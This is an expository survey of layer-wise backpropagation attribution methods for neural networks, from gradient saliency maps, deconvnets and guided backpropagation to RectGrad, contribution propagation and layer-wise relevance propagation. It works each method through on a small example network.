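# Layer-wise backpropagation attribution methods for neural networks

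## Attributing a network's output to its inputs

Layer-wise backpropagation attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. They start from a score at the output and pass it backward, one layer at a time, until every input feature has a share of it. The result is a heatmap over the pixels for an image classifier, or a number for each word or word fragment for a language model. The best-known methods, all from the 2010s, are guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and DeepLIFT. Researchers have since adapted LRP in particular to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

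Researchers usually compute such a map to check what a model relies on. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe medical images with artefacts that happen to correlate with the diagnosis in the available data. A classifier may learn the artefact instead of the disease, and an explanation can expose this before it harms a patient. However, researchers disagree about how far to trust the maps. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight methods and reported that the maps of all but DeepLIFT were independent of the parameters in the network's later layers.

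### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $a^{(l)}$ stands for all the values in layer $l$, and $a^{(0)} = x$ for the input, then

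$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_l\, a^{(l-1)} + b_l\right),$$

where the matrix $W_l$ holds the weights and $b_l$ the biases. Convolutions, the standard layers of image networks, fit the same formula, because one can write a convolution as a matrix multiplication. Training sets the weights and biases. Attribution methods take the trained network as they find it.

The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU and has one output per class. Each output is a logit, the network's raw score for that class, which Samek and colleagues interpret as the amount of evidence for or against the class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

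A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, three hidden units, no biases and two classes, A and B. Take the input $x = (2, 1)$:

| Hidden unit | Sum before ReLU | Value after ReLU | Weight into A | Weight into B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $3x_1 - 2x_2 = 4$ | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| $h_2$ | $-x_1 + 4x_2 = 2$ | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| $h_3$ | $x_1 - 3x_2 = -1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The logits are $A = 2h_1 - h_2 + h_3 = 6$ and $B = -h_1 + 3h_2 = 2$. Softmax converts them into probabilities of about 98.2% and 1.8%.

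Attribution methods normally explain A's logit of 6 rather than its probability of 98.2%. One reason is that the probability also depends on the logit of B, so explaining it would mix evidence for one class with evidence against the other. Another is that softmax flattens out near certainty. If A's logit rose from 6 to 7, its probability would increase by only about one percentage point. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) recounts that the researchers who developed the first visual explanations for probabilistic models already recognised that gradients diminish when a decision is nearly certain.

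### Weight times input, and what depth does to it

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define an attribution as a list of $N$ numbers $R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N$, one for each of the network's $N$ input features. Each number is that feature's contribution to a chosen output $c$, such as a logit. It is positive if the feature raises the output and negative if the feature lowers it.

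The output of a linear model, $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_Nx_N$, is a sum with one term per feature, so it is almost obvious that feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. Investing 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second gives a predicted total of 115,000, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. The weights alone rank the second investment higher, since an extra dollar there earns almost ten times as much. Both rankings are correct, because the derivative shows where to put the next dollar, while weight times input shows where the existing total came from.

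Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even in this case, when two features depend on each other, the coefficients no longer give adequate information about what each contributes. The arithmetic still holds for the model, but it becomes doubtful that a coefficient shows the importance of what its feature measures.

A deep network has no obvious attribution because the weight of each feature can change with the input. For the input (2, 1), the example network behaves exactly like a linear model. $h_3$ is switched off, the other two units pass their sums through unchanged, and $A = 2(3x_1 - 2x_2) - (-x_1 + 4x_2) = 7x_1 - 8x_2$. If the two inputs are swapped, so that $x = (1, 2)$, $h_1$ switches off as well and $A = x_1 - 4x_2$. The weight of the first feature drops from 7 to 1, although the network is unchanged. Every ReLU network divides the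 space of inputs into regions and applies a different linear function (plus a constant, if there are biases) in each. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses this fact to derive attributions for such networks.

A deep network can have very many of these regions. Samek and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth. They also ran VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" output changed much faster than the output itself.

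In the example network, removing a feature and multiplying it by its weight also no longer give the same attribution. They agree in a linear model because setting a feature to zero changes the output by exactly its weight times its value. In the example network, setting $x_1$ to zero takes A from 6 to −4, a loss of 10, whereas the local weight times the input gives 7 × 2 = 14. Setting $x_2$ to zero takes A from 6 up to 14, an effect of −8, which happens to agree with −8 × 1. The two removal effects add up to 2, not the 6 to be explained. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the five gradient-based and removal-based methods they compare, the attributions match the effect of removing every possible group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot record how features interact, so any such method for deep networks has to give up some property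 that holds in the linear case.

### The gradient as a product, and the idea of replacing its factors

The gradient of a logit is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input features. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also serves to train networks, computes it from the output backward by the chain rule of calculus. Sixt and colleagues write the calculation for a ReLU network as a product of matrices, which in the present notation is

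$$\nabla_x f_k = W_1^\top M_1\, W_2^\top M_2 \cdots W_n^\top v_k .$$

The vector $v_k$ selects the logit to be explained. Each $W_l^\top$ is the weight matrix of one layer with rows and columns exchanged, and each $M_l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that was active in the forward pass and a 0 for every unit that ReLU set to zero. One can merge each weight matrix with its mask, as *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) does, which leaves one matrix per layer. For logit A of the example:

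$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & -1 & 1\\ -2 & 4 & -3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ -1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}7\\ -8\end{pmatrix}$$

The calculation runs from right to left. It starts with the weights into A, (2, −1, 1). The mask sets the third to zero because $h_3$ was off, and multiplying by the first-layer weights then gives the gradient (7, −8). Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature gives gradient × input, here (7 × 2, −8 × 1) = (14, −8), which sums to 6. The same calculation for B gives the gradient (−6, 14) and gradient × input (−12, 14), which sums to 2. The first feature therefore counts for A and against B, and the second does the opposite.

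The 7 is also a sum over paths from $x_1$ to A. The path through $h_1$ contributes 3 × 2 = 6, the path through $h_2$ contributes (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the path through $h_3$ contributes nothing because its unit is off. Along each path, the chain rule multiplies the weights by the slope of every nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues consider keeping the weights but replacing the slopes with some other function. More broadly, the methods in this family keep the layer-by-layer backward pass but replace some of the matrices in the product with a different rule. For instance, a rule that counts only positive contributions would assign the whole score of $h_1$ to $x_1$, since $x_2$ enters $h_1$ with a negative weight.

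*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the structure common to such rules as "a backward recursion that routes mass from each neuron to its inputs". This suggests a working definition, in which a method belongs to the family if it passes a score from the chosen output back to the input, layer by layer, using a local rule that may differ from the chain rule. "Local" means that the split at each unit uses only what is available at that layer, such as weights, activations and the score arriving from the layer above. A unit's score is called its relevance, and the formula for splitting it is the propagation rule. Samek and colleagues write LRP in this form, with a forward pass that stores the activations and a backward pass that calls one redistribution function per layer. The user can plug different rules into that function.

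The plain gradient counts as a layer-wise backpropagation method that leaves the chain rule unchanged. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and reruns the network each time, does not count, nor do methods that treat the network as a black box and fit a simpler model to its responses. Integrated Gradients is a borderline case. It averages ordinary gradients at many points between two inputs, so each backward pass follows the chain rule and the averaging happens outside those passes. Researchers classify methods differently. Sixt and colleagues, for example, count the most basic LRP rule as a gradient method.

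Attribution methods differ in speed. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues obtained 2.4 explanations per second with occlusion, 5.8 with a version of Integrated Gradients that evaluated the network 25 times per image, and 204 with LRP, which needs a single backward pass.

Replacing a factor is also easy to program. Ancona and colleagues needed five lines of code to override the derivative of a nonlinearity in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Recent work on language models uses a similar technique. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, which changes the gradient but not the forward pass or the model's output. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) modifies the backward pass of a transformer and then computes gradient × input as usual.

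### Conservation

Once the chain rule is no longer compulsory, something else has to constrain the choice of rule. The most common constraint is conservation: relevance adds up to the same total in every layer. Samek and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, since all the relevance that flows into a unit from above flows out again to the units below. In symbols, with $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$,

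$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} .$$

If every layer conserves relevance and the output starts with its logit as relevance, the shares of the input features must sum to that logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness and note that layer-wise conservation implies it. Completeness is weaker because it concerns only the network's input and output.

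Gradient × input conserves relevance in the example network. Logit A starts with a relevance of 6. At the hidden layer, multiplying each derivative by its activation gives 2 × 4 = 8 for $h_1$, −1 × 2 = −2 for $h_2$ and 0 for $h_3$, which sum to 6. The 8 then splits into 12 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$, and the −2 splits into 2 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$. Adding these up by feature again gives 14 for $x_1$ and −8 for $x_2$, which also sum to 6.

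This works because the network has no biases. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive from this scaling property that the output equals the gradient times the input exactly. (Sarpong and Commey state that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions. That is too strict, as the example shows.)

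When a network has biases, gradient × input may no longer sum to the output. If $h_1$ has a bias of 1, it rises to 5 and A rises to 8, but gradient × input stays at (14, −8), which sums to 6. The missing 2 is the bias times the derivative of A with respect to it, 1 × 2. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that terms of this kind always make up the difference, and *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) confirmed this identity numerically, up to rounding error. The shortfall can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret count the running averages in batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, as implicit biases, and observed that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit ones. Rules that assign a share of the relevance to the bias therefore conserve relevance only up to that share.

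Conservation is still a weak constraint. The attributions (3, 3) and (6, 0) also sum to 6, so they satisfy it as well as (14, −8) does. The propagation rule alone determines how the total is divided among the inputs.

### The reference input

Many methods explain the difference between two outputs rather than the whole of one output. They compare the actual input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, or baseline, which represents the absence of anything to explain. The attributions then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who proposed Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), suggest a black image for image networks and a zero vector for text models. Sarpong and Commey also suggest the average of the data, samples from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image.

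In the example network, the all-zero input gives A = 0, so the difference is again 6. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients returns (14, −8), the same as gradient × input, because the same units stay active along the straight line from zero to $x$. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves this agreement for a class of networks whose output scales with their input, including bias-free ReLU networks.

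Changing the reference changes the attributions. If the reference is (2, 0), for which A = 14, only the second feature differs, so any method that is complete and gives nothing to unchanged features must assign −8 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_1$. If the reference is (0, 1), for which A = −4, the whole difference of 10 goes to $x_1$. Each result is right for its own comparison, but the choice of reference often rests on convention. Zero is a common default, yet in an image zero means black, and black pixels can themselves be evidence. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions against a black image confuse a pixel's importance to the model with its distance from zero.

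## Gradient maps and the first altered backward passes, 2010 to 2014

### The gradient as an explanation

The first gradient explanations were for classifiers other than deep networks. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2010, observed that most existing methods ranked features by their usefulness across a whole dataset. They wanted to know which features mattered for one particular input. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability that input $x$ belongs to the positive class, their explanation of the input $x_0$ is the gradient

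$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x = x_0}.$$

A positive entry means a small increase in that feature would raise the probability, and its size gives the strength of the effect. Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a second, smooth classifier to the first one's labels and differentiated that instead.

Baehrens and colleagues took their main test from drug discovery. They trained a probabilistic classifier on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed the gradient for 4,512 other compounds and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures promote mutations and that five others counteract them. Nine of the ten harmful substructures ranked near the top,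 and the tenth occurred in very few compounds. The five protective ones had a mean rank of 138.

The gradients were also consistent with a known exception among steroids. Epoxides, a group of substructures that usually promote mutations, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all the steroids that did. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to this effect. A single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden the difference. However, agreement with chemistry depends on the model as well as the explanation, because a correct gradient would have disagreed with the textbooks if the model had learned false chemistry.

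The gradient is useful to a chemist who wants to know which change to a molecule would make it safer. It does not divide the present score among the parts of the molecule, and it can be zero for a feature that decides the classification. Baehrens and colleagues illustrated this with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, the middle one belonging to a different class from the other two. Only the horizontal coordinate matters, but the probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so its gradient there is zero in every direction. They suggested using second derivatives instead, which show that the horizontal direction matters but not whether left or right is better. Where the probability is flat, second derivatives do not help either.

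### Saliency maps for deep image networks

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They had trained it on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their argument starts from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score $S_c$ of class $c$ by a linear function:

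$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative in the gradient $w$ and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They called the result a class saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would strongly affect the class score.

Taking absolute values removes the direction of the effect. In the example network, the gradient of logit A is (7, −8), so the saliency map is (7, 8). The second feature appears more important, although increasing it would lower A.

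Simonyan and colleagues wanted these maps partly for finding objects. The network was trained only on the class of each image, so the maps could help locate objects without extra labelling. The group took the pixels in the top 5% of saliency as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. Because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, they then used a standard segmentation program to extend both regions across the image. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, counting an image as correct if any of five guesses was right. The winning system, which was trained on object positions, had an error rate of 29.9%. The group's own 2012 entry did worse than its 2013 one, with an error rate of 50.0%, even though it was also trained on object positions.

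This is good evidence that the saliency maps contain information about where objects are, but weaker evidence that they explain the network's decisions, because the contest scored overlap with the object. If a network recognised boats by the surrounding water, a correct explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

### The deconvolutional network

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied the units inside a network. A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map that records where its pattern occurs. The first layer's filters act directly on pixels, so researchers could display them. For later layers, Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which input pattern had caused a strong activation.

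They used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of the original network in reverse. They put an image through the network, chose one activation and set all others in that layer to zero. They then repeated three steps for every layer down to the pixels:

1. **Unpool.** Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The forward pass records where each maximum was, and the deconvnet puts the signal back at that position. Zeiler and Fergus called these records "switches".
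2. **Rectify.** The deconvnet applies a ReLU to the signal travelling backward, which removes negative values. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either.
3. **Filter.** The deconvnet applies the same filters as the forward pass, flipped vertically and horizontally.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest activations beside the image patches that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards and dogs. One fifth-layer feature map responded to patches with little in common, and the reconstructions indicated that it was detecting the grass behind the objects.

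Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet pictures to improve the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had set the ImageNet record in 2012. Its first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail, and the second-layer pictures contained artefacts that Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step to two pixels. The top-five error rate on validation images fell from 18.1% in their copy of the original network to 16.5%. The deconvnet was only partly responsible for this improvement, because the shortage of filters for medium-sized detail was visible without it.

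Zeiler and Fergus checked the pictures by sliding a grey square across three test images. Covering the region shown in a feature map's picture sharply reduced that map's activity, so the picture corresponded to what the map had detected. But the class score sometimes depended more on another part of the image. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to lettering, but covering a wheel lowered the class score most. The pictures explained individual feature maps, and the strongest map does not necessarily determine the class.

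### Three ways through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient step by step. Both flip the filters at a convolution and return the signal to the recorded maximum at max-pooling, as the chain rule requires. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient stops the signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass and the deconvnet stops it if the signal itself is negative.

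Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation. If $z$ is the sum that entered the ReLU in the forward pass and $s$ is the signal arriving from above in the backward pass, the three methods pass on

$$\text{gradient: } s\cdot 1[z>0], \qquad \text{deconvnet: } s\cdot 1[s>0], \qquad \text{guided: } s\cdot 1[z>0]\cdot 1[s>0],$$

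where $1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

In the example network with input (2, 1), the hidden sums are 4, 2 and −1. The signal arriving from logit A is the list of weights into A, (2, −1, 1). Each method removes different entries from this list and then multiplies by the same first-layer weights:

| Method | Signal left at $h_1, h_2, h_3$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
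|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0) | 3·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 7 | −2·2 + 4·(−1) = −8 |
| Deconvnet | (2, 0, 1) | 3·2 + 1·1 = 7 | −2·2 + (−3)·1 = −7 |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 0, 0) | 3·2 = 6 | −2·2 = −4 |

The gradient and the deconvnet both assign 7 to $x_1$, but only by coincidence. In both cases, 6 comes through $h_1$. The remaining 1 comes through $h_2$ in the gradient, because $h_2$ counts against A and $x_1$ suppresses it, but through $h_3$ in the deconvnet, although $h_3$ is inactive for this input and has no influence on the output.

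Guided backpropagation ignores both of these routes and keeps only $h_1$, which was active and counts in favour of A. This removes half of the −8 for $x_2$, the part that comes from $x_2$ lowering A by activating $h_2$. The value at the input can still be negative, because no ReLU follows the last multiplication. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant that displays only positive evidence. In this variant, a pixel stands out only if a path through active units connects it to the output, with a positive derivative at every step.

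The altered passes also lose two useful properties of the gradient. In the example network, gradient × input sums to the logit, 6, but replacing the gradient with the deconvnet result gives a sum of 7, and replacing it with the guided backpropagation result gives 8. Sixt and colleagues also point out that a ReLU on the backward signal makes the backward pass nonlinear. One way to explain why the network favours A over B is to explain the difference between their logits, A − B. With the gradient, this gives the same result as explaining A and B separately and subtracting. With guided backpropagation, explaining the difference gives (9, −6), while subtracting the separate maps gives (9, −16).

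### Why Springenberg and colleagues combined the two masks

Guided backpropagation was a by-product of a paper about network design. Springenberg and colleagues had found that image networks worked well without max-pooling, and they wanted to see what such a network had learned. The deconvnet produced recognisable patterns for its first three layers but no sharp images for the higher ones.

The example network has no pooling and therefore no switches, and the deconvnet does not check which units were active, so its result for A is (7, −7) for every input. Springenberg and colleagues explained that this is acceptable in low layers, where one pattern is enough to describe what activates a unit. A unit in a high layer responds to many different-looking images, so a useful picture has to depend on the input image. Guided backpropagation gets this dependence from the record of active units instead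 of from switches. If the input of the example network changes to (1, 2), only $h_2$ is active, and it counts against A. The gradient is then (1, −4), and guided backpropagation returns (0, 0).

Guided backpropagation blocks negative signals because they come from units that reduce the activation being visualized. This is reasonable when the aim is to show what excites a unit, but harder to justify when explaining a classification, where evidence against the class is part of the answer.

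Springenberg and colleagues presented only pictures as evidence for guided backpropagation in their paper. They added max-pooling to their trained network so that the deconvnet would have switches, then compared the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation on the same images. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest results and worked equally well with and without switches. Because adding the pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures.

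They did not measure whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the network. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, calls such subjective evaluation a major limitation of visualisation research, since the people who propose a method usually judge it by visual inspection. Later work found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image whatever the class, so the sharpness of its maps was a poor guide to which pixels mattered.

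### RectGrad, a stricter version

RectGrad (Rectified Gradient) is a later method that extends guided backpropagation. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* to remove the scattered bright pixels typical of gradient maps. They suspected that irrelevant features pass through a network's ReLUs and then affect the gradient. To test this, they covered the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a patch of random noise. The patch could not help with classification, yet the trained network's gradient maps were not zero there.

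At each ReLU, RectGrad multiplies the unit's activation $a$ by the arriving signal $s$ and lets the signal through only if the product exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$s \;\longmapsto\; s\cdot 1[\,a\,s > \tau\,].$$

In the example network, the products of activation and backward signal are 4 × 2 = 8 for $h_1$, 2 × (−1) = −2 for $h_2$ and 0 × 1 = 0 for $h_3$. With $\tau = 0$, only $h_1$ passes, which gives (6, −4), as in guided backpropagation. At the input, RectGrad multiplies this signal by the feature values, which gives (12, −4), and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (12, 0). Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, RectGrad with a threshold of zero equals guided backpropagation times input with negative values set to zero.

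Kim and colleagues use a small linear function, $f = a_1 + 10a_2 - 100a_3 + 1000a_4$, at the point (3, 2, 1, 0) to justify using the product of activation and derivative. The largest activation is $a_1$, which adds only 3. The largest derivative belongs to $a_4$, which is zero and adds nothing. The largest product belongs to $a_2$, which adds 20, more than any other term.

In practice, the threshold is a percentile of the products in each layer. The maps hardly changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most units in a ReLU network are inactive and their products are zero. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for their main comparisons on ImageNet. Thresholds above the 95th percentile left mainly the wing spots in the map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly.

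Kim and colleagues also measured whether the highlighted pixels mattered. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with a constant value, retrained the network on the altered images and recorded its accuracy. Accuracy should fall if the ranking is good, so lower scores are better. Averaged over different amounts of removal, the score was 0.5562 for a random ranking, 0.5568 for the plain gradient, 0.5504 for guided backpropagation and 0.5385 for RectGrad. The plain gradient was no better than a random ranking, and even RectGrad's lead was small. RectGrad did much better in the opposite test, which removes the pixels ranked lowest, scoring 0.3382 against 0.4438 for a random ranking. Lower scores are better in this test too.

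These results support using RectGrad to discard irrelevant pixels in small images. Kim and colleagues also used example pictures to argue that its maps change when the class changes, but Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad's maps, among others, are independent of the later layers.

### Contribution propagation

While these methods altered the gradient, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) divided up the score itself in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, using a method they called contribution propagation. They objected to the gradient because it does not show where the current output came from. For the linear classifier $f = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, the gradient is (2, 2) at both (3, −1) and (−1, 3), but the contributions are (6, −2) and (−2, 6).

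To extend contributions to a network with several layers, Landecker and colleagues start at the final classifier, which is linear, and give each of its inputs the product of weight and value. They then work backward with the rule

$$C(i) = \sum_j C(i \mid j)\, C(j).$$

Here $C(j)$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to the classification, and $C(i \mid j)$ is the fraction of it that unit $j$ passes to its input $i$. The fractions for each unit lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The contributions in every layer therefore have the same total, which is the conservation property described earlier. The classifier in the experiments had no bias, so none of the total was assigned to one.

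The fractions depend on the type of unit. Their networks alternated between two types, neither of which was a ReLU. A maximum unit passes its whole contribution to its largest input, or divides it equally among the largest inputs if several tie. A template unit responds more strongly the closer its inputs are to a stored pattern, and inputs that match the pattern well receive larger fractions. The fraction for input $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,(x_i - p_i)^2)$, where $p_i$ is the stored value and $\beta$ sets how strict the comparison is. For example, a template unit with $\beta = 1$ and a contribution of 6 might have two inputs, one that matches exactly and one that is off by 1. The fractions are then about 0.73 and 0.27, so the inputs receive about 4.4 and 1.6.

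Since no fraction is negative, a unit's inputs always receive contributions with the same sign as the unit's own. Within the network, an input therefore cannot count against the unit it feeds, even if it fits the template badly. Evidence against the class can enter only at the final classifier.

Landecker and colleagues tested the method on a very simple task with a known answer, which is a more direct check than judging the sharpness of a picture. They trained a network to distinguish an L from an inverted L, using 20 noisy images and two templates centred on the corners of the shapes. They then showed it images with nine different shapes in a grid, including one L and one inverted L. The method assigned positive contributions to the pixels around the L and negative ones to those around the inverted L.

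## Layer-wise relevance propagation, 2015

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP divides a score among the inputs of ordinary networks, whose units add up weighted inputs. Contribution propagation had done this only for two unusual types of unit. LRP also works for bag-of-words classifiers, an older type that describes an image by the small visual patterns it contains.

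Bach and colleagues had two objections to using the gradient at the input. The gradient has no direct relationship to the value of the score. They also wanted to explain why the score differs from zero, the point at which their classifiers were undecided, but the gradient may point toward a nearby peak with an even higher score rather than toward an input with a score of zero. They considered a Taylor expansion around an input whose score is zero, but such inputs are hard to find for a deep network. A search close to the original image can end at one that looks the same to a person, so the difference between the two explains nothing. LRP avoids this search because it does not need a second input.

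### From the logit to the pixels

LRP starts by giving the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its logit. Each unit then divides its relevance among its inputs. If input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and is connected to unit $j$ by the weight $w_{ij}$, it contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to the unit's sum, $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The simplest rule, now called LRP-0, shares relevance in proportion to these contributions:

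$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The first formula gives the message that unit $j$ sends down to input $i$. The second adds up the messages to $i$ from the layer above. LRP repeats both steps until it reaches the pixels. The ReLU needs no rule of its own because a unit's relevance is the same before and after it.

In the example network, logit A is 6, and the three hidden units contribute 8, −2 and 0 to it. LRP-0 uses these contributions as the units' relevances. It then divides the relevance of each hidden unit between the inputs in proportion to their contributions to that unit. For $h_1$, $x_1$ contributes 6 and $x_2$ contributes −2, which sum to 4, so $x_1$ receives 6/4 × 8 = 12 and $x_2$ receives −2/4 × 8 = −4. The relevance of $h_2$, which is −2, splits in the same way into 2 for $x_1$ and −4 for $x_2$, bringing the totals to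 14 and −8.

These fractions can be negative or greater than 1, unlike those in contribution propagation, which stay between 0 and 1. $x_1$ receives 150% of the relevance of $h_1$, and $x_2$ receives −50%. A negative fraction lets an input count against the unit it feeds.

The result (14, −8) is the same as that of gradient × input, and later work proved that the two methods agree in ReLU networks generally. However, the LRP-0 formula contains no derivative, so one can also apply it to units that are not differentiable.

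### LRP-ε and the relevance it absorbs

LRP-0 divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions cancel. For example, a unit with contributions of 5 and −4.99 has a sum of 0.01. If its relevance is 1, it sends messages of 500 and −499. Bach and colleagues therefore added a stabiliser $\varepsilon$ that moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

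where $\mathrm{sign}(z_j)$ is 1 if $z_j$ is zero or positive and −1 if it is negative. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the messages shrink to 250 and −249.5. They now add up to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the unit's relevance.

Without a bias, a unit passes on the fraction $|z_j| / (|z_j| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance. The loss is small if $|z_j|$ is large compared with $\varepsilon$ and almost total if $|z_j|$ is much smaller. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the example network, the output unit passes on 6/7 of its relevance, $h_1$ passes on 4/5 and $h_2$ passes on 2/3. The inputs receive 9.37 and −5.03, which sum to 4.34 instead of 6.

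The losses can be useful. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues note that $\varepsilon$ drives the relevance of units with weak net contributions toward zero, which makes the heatmap sparser. They recommend LRP-0 only for simple functions such as a network's top layers, because it becomes noisy in deep networks. However, $\varepsilon$ filters in this way only if it is large enough. The default in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a current software package, is one millionth, which does little more than prevent division by zero. Bach and colleagues tried values as high as 100 on photographs.

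### LRP-αβ

The second remedy treats positive and negative contributions separately, so they cannot cancel in the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j .$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, $z_{ij}^-$ is the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the corresponding totals for the unit. The user chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

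Without a bias, each set of fractions adds up to 1, so the unit's inputs together receive $(\alpha - \beta)R_j$. This equals $R_j$ only if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their setting of α = 2 and β = −1 is the same as α = 2 and β = 1 here. Later papers, including *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), use the minus sign. The condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$ guarantees conservation only if a unit has both positive and negative contributions. A unit with only positive contributions would pass on $\alpha R_j$, which is twice its relevance when α = 2.

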